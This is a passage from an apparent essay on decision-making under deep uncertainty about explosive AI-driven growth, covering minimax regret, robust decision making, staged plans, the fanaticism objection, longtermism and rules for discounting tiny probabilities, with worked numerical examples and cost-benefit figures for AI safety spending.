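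This agreement depends on how well flexible preparation works. If it cut the loss from 40 to 30 instead of 15, it would be the best option only for weights between 3% and 10.8%. The superforecasters would then favor doing nothing, and the AI experts would favor preparing fully. The government might therefore learn more from testing its payment system than from commissioning another forecast.

### Rules that ignore the weight

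A government that refuses to give explosive growth a probability could judge each act by its worst outcome, a rule called maximin. The worst total costs are 40 for doing nothing, 15.3 for flexible preparation and 8 for full preparation, so it would prepare fully. Judging by the median outcome instead would require a rough probability, since the government would do nothing as long as it thought explosive growth was less than 50% likely.

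Minimax regret is meant to be less pessimistic. An act's regret in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best act for that scenario, and the rule is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.

| Act | Regret if growth is explosive | Regret if growth is ordinary | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Flexible preparation | 7.3 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Full preparation | 0 | 3 | 3 |

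Under minimax regret, the government would prepare fully, spending 3% of GDP, whatever the probability of explosive growth, even one in a million. If it instead minimised expected cost, it would prepare fully only if that probability were above 27%. Dropping the probabilities because they seem too speculative can therefore give the extreme model more influence on the decision.

Under minimax regret, the choice can also depend on options that are rejected. Suppose the government could subsidise rapid adoption of AI, which would gain 5% of GDP if growth stayed ordinary but lose 300% (three years of output) if it became explosive. The government would reject the subsidy, because its largest regret is 292. But the possible gain of 5 raises the regret of full preparation in the ordinary case from 3 to 8, while the largest regret of flexible preparation is still 7.3. The government should therefore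 switch from full to flexible preparation, even though the outcomes of both are the same as before.

Planners who cannot agree on one weight may at least agree on a range. If they judge each act by its highest expected cost for any weight from 1% to 10%, flexible preparation is best, at 1.8. If someone extends the range to 30%, full preparation is best, at 4.5 compared with 4.8. Only the highest weight matters, so the planner with the most extreme view can decide the outcome. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object to several such rules because they give extreme probability estimates too much power. A more permissive rule allows any act that is best for at least one weight in the range. For weights from 1% to 30%, all three acts qualify, so this rule would not help the planners choose.

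### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed another approach, robust decision making, around 2000. Its purpose, as Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, puts it, is to produce better decisions and not better predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

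1. The people involved set out their goals, the acts they are considering, what they are uncertain about, and how these are connected.
2. Analysts use computer models to test each act in a large number of possible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions that cause each act to fail.
4. They compare the acts' strengths and weaknesses, or return to the first step with an improved act, until the decision-makers settle on one.

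In the preparation example, analysts might vary how soon explosive growth starts, how fast it is and how quickly the government can expand its payments. They might find that flexible preparation fails mainly when growth takes off faster than the government can expand payments. They would not need to estimate the probability of a fast take-off to find this weakness. The planners could then add a small team to keep the system ready, and test the revised plan.

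Mogensen and Thorstad describe an application from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. They simulated varied energy users who could learn about new technologies. There were far too many possible combinations of settings to run, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 to represent them. They then focused on the five settings that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret.

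The combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either learned from early adopters or benefited from technology that became cheaper with scale. Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only at the end, when they mapped which policy was best for different chances of severe climate damage and of an economy with these features. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. The map serves the same purpose as the range from 1.2% to 27%, but with two uncertain quantities instead of one.

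There is little direct evidence that this method leads to better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results, and that existing studies look at how people use the tools and what they think of them.

### Good enough across the widest range

The analysts still need a standard for choosing between acts that fail in different futures. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the act that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

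Suppose the government considers an expected cost of up to 2% of GDP good enough. Doing nothing meets this standard for weights up to 5%, and flexible preparation meets it for weights up to 11.3%. Full preparation never meets it, because it costs at least 3%. For any standard between about 0.5% and 4.35% of GDP, flexible preparation is good enough over the widest range of weights. With a standard of 5%, full preparation is, so the government's choice of standard can change which option it favors.

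Mogensen and Thorstad's case for robustness is that an act which looks best on someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. But they see a problem with looking for the act that does well across the "widest" range of probabilities. To compare ranges, the planner has to measure the size of each one, and that measure looks like a probability. For example, if the government treated every weight from 0% to 30% as equally likely, its overall probability of explosive growth would be 15%, and it could use that figure to minimise expected cost.

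They offer the possible reply that when evidence is vague, there may be no single correct probability. In that case, no member of the set of acceptable probabilities is the true one, so a measure of the set's size would not be a probability. They admit that this reply fails when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

The problem doesn't arise in the preparation example, because every act's range of acceptable weights starts at zero. The range from 0% to 11.3% contains the range from 0% to 5%, so it is wider however the planner measures it. With three or more scenarios, one act may do well in one region and another in a different region. The planner then has to decide which region matters more.

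Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy from voting to defend choosing the act that is acceptable for the most weights over the act that is best for the most weights. They treat each possible weight as a voter. Choosing the act that is most often best is like giving each voter one vote, which allows similar candidates to split their support. In the preparation example, full preparation is best for weights from 27% to 100%, or 73% of all possible weights, and flexible preparation is best for about 26%. If full preparation came in three versions, each best for a third of its range, each would get about 24% and flexible preparation would win.

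Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. Adding similar acts takes no votes away from the existing ones if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. Lempert and colleagues usually set the standard by regret, because decision-makers want a choice that will not look foolish compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed level, because regret depends on which acts are on the list. They add that a disaster nobody could have prevented is still a disaster, even though regret would be small. Their defence of robust satisficing is tentative, because they accept that some other voting method might be better than approval voting.

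### Staged plans with warning signs

The government does not have to make the whole decision now. It could pay 0.3 for flexible preparation and, if a warning sign appears, pay another 2.7 for full preparation. Suppose the sign would appear in 80% of explosive cases, early enough for full preparation to cut the loss from 15 to 5, and in 2% of ordinary cases. Starting from a weight of 3%, the weight after the sign is

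0.03 × 0.8 / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.02), or about 55%

This weight is above the break-even weight of 27%, so the government should move to full preparation. The staged plan has an expected cost of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for flexible preparation alone. If the sign also appeared in 10% of ordinary cases, the weight would rise only to 20%. Acting on the sign would then be a mistake, because false alarms would raise the staged plan's expected cost to 0.84.

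People with different starting weights can also agree on the trigger. If the more reliable sign appears, anyone who started with a weight above about 0.9% should move to full preparation. Late preparation may work less well than early preparation, but it is still worthwhile for someone who started at 3% if it cuts the loss to about 10 or less.

GDP growth may change too late to serve as a warning sign. The inputs to the Anthropic Institute's scenarios are more promising signs. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. By their formulas, the figure at the start of 2028 would be 2.2% in the modest scenario, 3.9% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. A government could decide now to take the next step if the figure exceeds, say, 6%. The measure needs to improve first, because the 1.4% combines data on how people use Anthropic's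 AI, Claude, with a rough adjustment to a survey of firms. An error of a percentage point or two could make the modest scenario look like the substantial one.

A staged plan's value depends on how reliable its warning sign is. In this example, one in five explosive cases occurs without the sign, and the government then suffers the full loss of 15. If a danger would give no warning, the government has to decide in advance how much protection to pay for.

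### Is the list of scenarios a hidden set of weights?

Critics of scenario analysis can object, and are partly right, that planners who avoid probabilities have merely hidden them in the list of scenarios. A government that leaves explosive growth off its list will do nothing, just as if it had given the explosive model zero weight. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophes, while O'Neill and colleagues include human extinction, so a planner could reach different conclusions from the two sets of scenarios even though neither comes with probabilities.

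How much a scenario's inclusion matters depends on how the planner uses the list. If the planner treats all listed scenarios as equally likely, adding a second version of explosive growth raises its combined weight from one half to two thirds. Counting the share of simulated futures in which an act succeeds has the same fault. Break-even weights avoid it because they only show that flexible preparation is worth its cost if explosive growth has a weight above 1.2%. Listing explosive growth therefore doesn't commit anyone to thinking it likely, and someone who gives it zero weight can accept the result and still vote to do nothing.

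Planners can also make the list harder to manipulate by asking opponents of the preferred plan to add scenarios in which they expect it to fail. The planners then calculate how likely each added scenario would have to be to change the decision. If nobody thinks a scenario is that likely, they can keep the plan and publish the threshold probability.

This procedure works less well as the stakes grow. Suppose an opponent adds a scenario in which only full preparation would prevent a loss worth 1,000 years of output. With explosive growth still at 3%, full preparation becomes the best act if the new scenario has a probability above about 1 in 42,000. If the loss is a million years of output, 1 in 42 million is enough. Few people could confidently say that a scenario is less likely than that, so the planners need another way to decide whether such a small probability should determine their choice.

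## The fanaticism objection and when it applies

A large enough payoff can make almost any probability decisive, as it did at the end of the preparation example. Many philosophers think a decision rule is flawed if it lets a tiny chance outweigh everything else, and they call such a rule fanatical. Critics of work on AI risk often raise the same objection. It is a serious objection to some arguments for that work, but it does not apply to a forecast merely because an unlikely model accounts for most of the mean.

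### What fanaticism claims

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism by comparing two options. The safe option gives a finite value v for certain. The risky option gives a finite value V with probability ε and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism is the view that for every v, however large, and every ε above zero, however small, some V makes the risky option better.

Anyone who maximizes expected value has to accept this, because the risky option has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than v/ε. If v is one life saved and ε is one in a trillion, any V above a trillion lives is enough. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The donor could instead fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. That research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy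 lives in the distant future, so it has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

Someone whose utility has a ceiling can reject fanaticism. With a gamma of 2, no rise in consumption can add more than 1 to utility, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of infinite wealth is worth at most a trillionth, which is less than a guaranteed gain of 0.01.

Fanaticism is a claim about every probability, however small. A forecaster who lets a 3% chance of a 706-fold rise in output control a decision can, without contradicting themselves, refuse a similar gamble when the chance is one in a trillion.

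### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Critics often call an argument "Pascalian" if it relies on a small chance of a large payoff. The name comes from Pascal's wager and also covers a newer puzzle, Pascal's mugging. Both have faults that an argument about explosive growth need not have.

In his wager, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief might bring an infinite reward. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so it doesn't matter how strong the evidence for God is. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) repeats the traditional reply that a different god might punish that belief forever. If infinite reward and infinite punishment are both possible, expected value cannot rank the choices.

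An uncapped hyperbolic model has the same fault if speeding up AI and slowing it down might each lead to infinite output. Fanaticism can arise even when payoffs are finite, and then the probability still matters. For someone who maximises expected value, halving the probability ε doubles the payoff V needed to justify the risk.

In 2009, Nick Bostrom described Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If you reply that the promise has only a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, the stranger raises the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A sensible defence is to lower the probability as the promise grows, because the stranger wants the wallet and can promise more without offering any new evidence.

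A growth model ties the payoff to assumptions that other people can check. Nobody can turn a 706-fold rise in output into a 706-million-fold one without defending a faster or longer explosion. But an opponent acts much like Pascal's mugger if they add a loss of a million years of output to the scenarios because a smaller loss would not change the decision.

### Is a few percent a tiny probability?

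According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet would have ignored probabilities of around 1 in 100,000, Émile Borel would have ignored those of 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton sets the threshold at 1 in 2 quadrillion. A probability of 3% is about 3,000 times Condorcet's threshold, the highest of the three.

People also take ordinary precautions against much smaller risks. A homeowner who buys fire insurance is usually covering a risk well below 1% a year. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Shulman and Thornley explain that American safety agencies estimate what people would pay to lower their risk of dying this year, often by 1 in 10,000. The Department of Transportation's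 main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life saved, or $1,180 per person for a 1-in-10,000 reduction.

Some people treat a 1% chance as zero. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. Wilkinson uses these results to argue that we should not trust the intuition that fanaticism is absurd. They are also a reason to distrust the feeling that a model with a 3% weight is too unlikely to matter.

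### Three probabilities

The explosive model's weight is only one of three numbers that determine how likely an act is to help:

- the model weight;
- the chance of the outcome under that model, such as a catastrophe during explosive growth;
- the chance that the act changes the outcome, for example by preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

Multiplying them gives the probability that the act prevents a catastrophe in an explosive economy. The table uses invented figures to compare a large safety programme with a single donation to it.

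| | Model weight | Chance of catastrophe under the model | Chance that the act prevents it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large programme | 3% | 10% | 10% | 3 in 10,000 |
| One donation | 3% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 million |

The programme, like measure A in the earlier examples, lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Multiplying that by the 3% weight on the explosive model gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is higher than the 1 in 10,000 risks that safety agencies routinely put a price on. The donation has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe if the explosive model is right, so the 3% weight reduces its overall chance to 3 in 100 million.

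Both rows use the same 3% forecast, so critics are wrong to blame it for the donation's tiny product, which is small because one donor can do so little. It also matters whether we judge the donation alone. Suppose 10,000 such donations would pay for the whole programme. Donors who ignored chances below 1 in a million would each give nothing, but a government following the same rule could consider funding all of it. Thorstad accepts that projects to protect the long-term future are more likely to pass such a threshold if we judge them collectively.

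The fanaticism objection therefore has force when the product is tiny or when the payoff has no limit. In the second case, even a 3 in 10,000 chance of a large enough payoff can justify sacrificing any finite good.

### How future lives remove the limit

A ceiling on each person's utility limits the payoff only if the number of people is fixed. A population 1,000 times as large, living equally well, has 1,000 times as much total utility. Wilkinson defines totalism as the view that one outcome is better than another if its lives contain more total value. The positronium example involves many separate lives so that readers who think a single life can have only limited value still have to answer it.

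The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad quotes, starts from Bostrom's estimate that there could be 10^52 happy people in the future, and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. That leaves an expected 10^48 future people. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 would then save an expected 10^28 lives, a billion billion times the number of people now alive. But the act has only a 1 in 10^24 chance of saving the 10^52 lives.

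Rejecting totalism may not avoid the problem. Suppose we care about the average quality of life, and N people with average welfare a will exist whatever we do. Adding n people with welfare w raises the average by about n·(w − a)/N, as long as n is small compared with N. Twice as many new people therefore count for about twice as much, as they would under totalism, which adds up welfare across lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves similar results for a wide range of theories, and argues that the actual population unaffected by our choices may be large enough for these results to matter in practice.

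### Tarsney's test of the long-run case

Longtermism is the view that the far future mainly determines what we ought to do, at least in our most important decisions. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests this view by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health would add about 10,000 healthy years of life, at about $3,000 per life saved. Spending it on preventing human extinction would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

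Tarsney deliberately chooses a low figure for the second option, assuming that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only to improve its chance of survival, that chance would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 2 trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

Even if the donation saved humanity, its effect would not last for ever. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have taken its place. Tarsney calls both "nullifying events", because after either one it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If they occur at a rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−r·t).

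In the steady-state model, humanity never leaves the solar system and continues to produce 6 billion healthy years of life each year. The donation's expected gain, in healthy years, is then about

(2 × 10^−14) × (6 × 10^9)/r = 0.00012/r

This is more than 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, which means less than one nullifying event every 83 million years.

In the cubic-growth model, humanity begins to settle other stars in a thousand years, spreading in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, and each supports 300 million people on average. If r is the annual event rate, the sum of t³·e^(−r·t) over all future years is 6/r⁴, so dividing r by ten makes the expected gain about 10,000 times as large while the settlers remain within our galaxy. The donation beats public health if r is below 0.000135, or one event every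 7,400 years.

| Average time between nullifying events | Steady state: gain compared with public health | Cubic growth: gain compared with public health |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Nobody knows the rate of nullifying events or which growth model is right, so Tarsney combines the possibilities, and the least likely ones contribute most of the expected value. Suppose the cubic-growth model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and, if it is, nullifying events have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being as rare as one every million years. This combination has a probability of one in a million, but it is enough to make the donation at least 47 times as good as public health in expectation. Tarsney also allows a one-in-a-million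 chance that each settled star could support 10^25 simulated people. The donation is then about 160 billion times as good as public health, and almost all of this comes from a combination of assumptions with a probability of one in a trillion. The probability that those assumptions hold and the donation also makes a difference is 2 in 10^26.

To measure how much a choice depends on extreme outcomes, Tarsney trims the same amount of probability from the best and worst outcomes of each option until a different option looks best. A bet that costs 1 and pays 706 with a probability of 3% looks good until we trim about 2.9% from each end. Tarsney thinks the donation's advantage could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10^−18 or less. Someone more optimistic about space settlement and about what $1 million can achieve might need to trim 10^−8 or more.

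Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to worry that relying on them is fanatical.

### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts expected value and argues instead that the payoff may be much smaller than longtermists think. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f·r, so its value is

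f·r × v/r = f·v

Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life. Halving the risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can also expect a shorter future.

The result changes if later centuries are more valuable, but a high risk still limits the gain from reducing it. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% a century, and about 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%.

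For pessimists, then, reducing risk has astronomical value only if the danger will soon pass. The claim that it will is called the time of perils hypothesis. In the table, the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period. The figures are the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
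|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall unconvincing. One is that humanity will become wiser, and another is that richer societies will spend more on safety. But in the economic model behind the second reason, the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mainly fear new technology. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, which is a large omission for AI risk.

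*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that AI is a danger humanity passes through once, so the risk may not return every century. It gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which is far from tiny. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the writer replied that it was a subjective judgement.

Even a brief safety measure is more valuable if the risk of extinction later falls. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, gives an example in which the risk is 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for the first five years adds about 29 years to humanity's expected future over a 10,000-year period. If the risk stayed at 0.22%, the same measure would add 2.5 years.

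The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies to Thorstad that the time of perils hypothesis does not have to be probable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Take a 1% chance of the best case in the table, with a dangerous period of two centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, and a 99% chance that the danger never passes. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

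0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160 = 1.7 centuries

The unlikely case supplies 94% of this, much as the explosive model supplied most of expected output. Thorstad concedes that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version would give risk reduction astronomical value. But he thinks advocates have to argue for the 1%. The strong version requires the risk to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and never rise again. If the danger sometimes returned, the future would be worth much less. Yetter-Chappell replied in a comment on Thorstad's post that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that the chance of a lasting fall would have to be essentially zero to cancel such a large payoff, and that an estimate that low would be very hard to justify.

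Thorstad's broader strategy is to reduce the expected payoff by a few orders of magnitude at a time. Suppose the best longtermist project seems 10^15 times as good as its rivals. Giving the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 1 in 100,000 reduces that to 10^10, and doubts about the moral theory or about whether the future would be good reduce it further. These doubts may not remove the whole advantage, especially for someone who starts from 10^52 future people. But each time longtermists answer a doubt about a claim by saying "it still has some chance of being true," they lower the probability on which their case depends. Thorstad points out that after enough of these answers, that probability can fall below even Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion.

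### Is work on AI risk fanatical?

A government can justify work on AI risk without astronomical stakes. Shulman and Thornley's calculation, like Jones's estimates of how much society should spend, doesn't rely on counting distant generations. They consider a ten-year, $400 billion American programme to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume that it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which they consider cautious. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 1 in 1,800, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.

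The programme that Shulman and Thornley evaluate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They value each life at $7 million and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that comes from the lives of Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if future generations count for nothing.

AI safety and governance would take up to $10 billion of the money. On the same assumptions, and counting only Americans alive today, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade by about 1 in 52,000. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, or about 1% a decade, so the spending would have to remove only about 0.2% of the risk to break even. If the risk were 100 times lower, the spending would have to remove 18% of it.

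The argument therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove. The median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. That estimate is a judgement made before the recent advances in AI. Thorstad thinks there is too little evidence that the near-term risk is high or that we can reduce it. Someone who agrees can reject the programme as a poor use of money without relying on the fanaticism objection.

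Fanaticism matters more in deciding how far to go to reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that put overwhelming weight on future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk. It might, for example, build self-sustaining underground colonies and permanently cut their residents off from the rest of the world. A government that relied on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would stop well short of such measures.

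Donors face a harder test than governments, because they could give the money to global health instead. The table compares four estimates of what $1 million can do, assuming that a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people and that every dollar is equally effective. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Tarsney cites Benjamin Todd's more optimistic 2017 estimate that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

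| Estimate | Chance that $1 million prevents a catastrophe | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 1 in 10 million | $2,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill (lower bound) | 1 in 100 million | $20,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley (cautious estimate) | 1 in 400 million | $80,000 |
| Tarsney (lower bound) | 2 in 100 trillion | $10 billion |

Public health programmes can save a life for about $3,000. If Todd is right, reducing extinction risk is the better choice even for a donor who ignores future generations. On the other three estimates, it is better only if the donor counts future lives. The donor is then relying on a payoff with no obvious limit and a chance of 1 in 100 million or less of preventing extinction.

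## Rules that avoid fanaticism and what each one costs

Few people would give up a guaranteed benefit for a one-in-a-billion chance of a larger one. Yet a series of trades that each look sensible leads to that choice. The series starts with saving one life for certain. Each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and cuts the chance of saving them by a tenth, first from 100% to 90%, then to 81%, and so on.

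| Trades accepted | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 billion |
| 33 | 3% | 10^33 |
| 197 | 1 in a billion | 10^197 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of lives saved by nine, so it is hard to say which one to refuse. But anyone who accepts them all gives up a certain rescue for one that will almost certainly fail.

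Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell the story with smaller steps in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each later trade offers ten times as many years at a probability another 0.1% lower. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of working, and its owner dies that night.

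They show that every theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three faults:

- **Recklessness:** this is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** B can be better than A, and C better than B, without C being better than A.

The proof uses the trades to show that two assumptions together imply recklessness. The first is that a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability, which lets the devil make every trade an improvement. The second is that betterness is transitive, so the last ticket is better than the first.

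Someone who gives up transitivity can welcome every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But they might pay a little for each of the 197 trades, then pay again to get the original certain rescue back, and have only lost money. Most philosophers therefore look for a rule that stops the trades somewhere. For a forecaster, it matters whether the rule stops them before or after the chance falls to 3%.

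Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or fund one of two projects. The growth project saves 706 lives if an explosive-growth model with a 3% weight is right. The long shot has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 21.2 billion lives, including people not yet born. Otherwise, the projects save nobody. Each saves about 21.2 lives on average, so a donor who maximises the expected number of lives saved ranks them equally and prefers either to the certain rescue.

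### A ceiling on value

To prevent fanaticism about large populations, a ceiling has to apply to the value of the whole outcome, and not only to each person's utility. For example, a donor could value n good lives at

n/(1 + n/1,000,000)

Small numbers of lives then count almost in full, but no number is worth more than 1 million. The 706 lives are worth 705.5, so the growth project's expected value is still about 21, and the donor funds it. The long shot's expected value is at most 1 million divided by 1 billion, or 0.001, so the donor turns it down. With this kind of formula, the donor makes the same two choices for any ceiling between about 35 lives and 1 billion, so they don't need to know its exact value.

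The drawback appears when the stakes approach the ceiling. Saving 10 million people for certain is worth about 909,000 on this scale, while a 90% chance of saving 8 billion is worth about 900,000, so the donor would choose the 10 million. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, one coin toss gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The alternative gives 10^80 happy years on heads but adds a second to the misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, avoiding that second matters more than all the extra happy years.

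A ceiling on value can also encourage bets on unlikely theories. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too, but can't rule out that a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, may have the higher expected value.

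The ceiling also makes choices depend on things that nobody can affect. Suppose a distant galaxy has a 90% chance of containing 10 million good lives, whatever we do. We choose between policies X and Y, and their results and the number of lives in the galaxy both depend on the same unknown fact.

| Number of good lives | If the fact is true (90%) | If it is false (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 10 million | 0 |
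| Added by X | 8 billion | 0 |
| Added by Y | 0 | 10 million |
| Total with X | 8.01 billion | 0 |
| Total with Y | 10 million | 10 million |

If the galaxy were empty, the donor would choose X, which offers 800 times as many lives as Y with nine times the probability. With the galaxy included, Y guarantees a total of 10 million lives, and the donor chooses it for the same reason as before. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a case like this, even when the rejected policy offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability.

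Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection, after an older argument against judging the world by average welfare. If we judge by average welfare, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Similarly, someone who rejects fanaticism may have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a policy today.

This seemingly strong objection relies on separability, the general principle that adding the same faraway prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that separability can't be right if the number of good lives is all that matters. Russell's counterexample uses a lottery, W, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. W creates 2 lives if heads first comes up on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities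 but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on).

W is clearly better than X or Y. By separability, a world with W both here and in a distant galaxy should be better than one with X here and Y there. But Russell links X and Y with an extra coin flip. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. On tails, they swap. X and Y together therefore always create twice as many lives as W, just as two copies of W do, so separability implies that one of two identical worlds is better than the other.

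Fanatics face this contradiction too, so they can't claim that only their opponents let distant galaxies affect their choices. Separability could still hold for prospects with a limited number of outcomes, which would be enough to support fanaticism, but Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to accept separability only in those cases.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies with a different restriction, that choices should not depend on faraway events that are statistically independent of the options, as events in ancient Egypt usually are. Russell's X and Y depend on the same coin, so the restricted principle avoids the contradiction. But together with the ban on stochastically dominated options, it still implies fanaticism and almost every other verdict of expected value theory, which leaves hardly any room for caution about risk. Someone who thinks it is reasonable to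 prefer saving one person for certain to a 50% chance of saving three therefore has a reason to reject even the restricted principle.

Russell also describes ways to keep a ceiling without the Egyptology problem. One is to give each region of the universe its own ceiling and add up the results. But then no improvement in one galaxy, however large, can make up for a big enough loss in another. Alternatively, the donor could value n lives at −2^(−n). This value never rises above zero, and adding a known number of lives to every outcome shrinks all the values by the same factor, so the addition never changes the donor's choice. But if n can be negative, to represent lives of suffering, the value can fall without limit. Tiny risks of terrible outcomes then dominate every decision, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

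### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting.

A 3% chance is far above all the thresholds listed earlier, so the donor would still fund the growth project. They would reject the long shot under Condorcet's or Borel's threshold but fund it under Monton's, which is 2 million times smaller than one in a billion. A donor using Monton's threshold would accept the first 334 trades in the series and refuse the 335th.

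Monton argues that people live only once. Expected value is a good guide when someone makes many similar choices and the results average out. Over 80 years, a person who took a gamble with a 3% chance of winning every year would have a 91% chance of winning at least once, but a person who took a one-in-a-billion gamble every day would have only about a 1 in 34,000 chance. Wilkinson replies that this reasoning makes sense for choices about one's own life, but that many people's decisions together determine how well the world goes, and if enough of them take such gambles, some will succeed.

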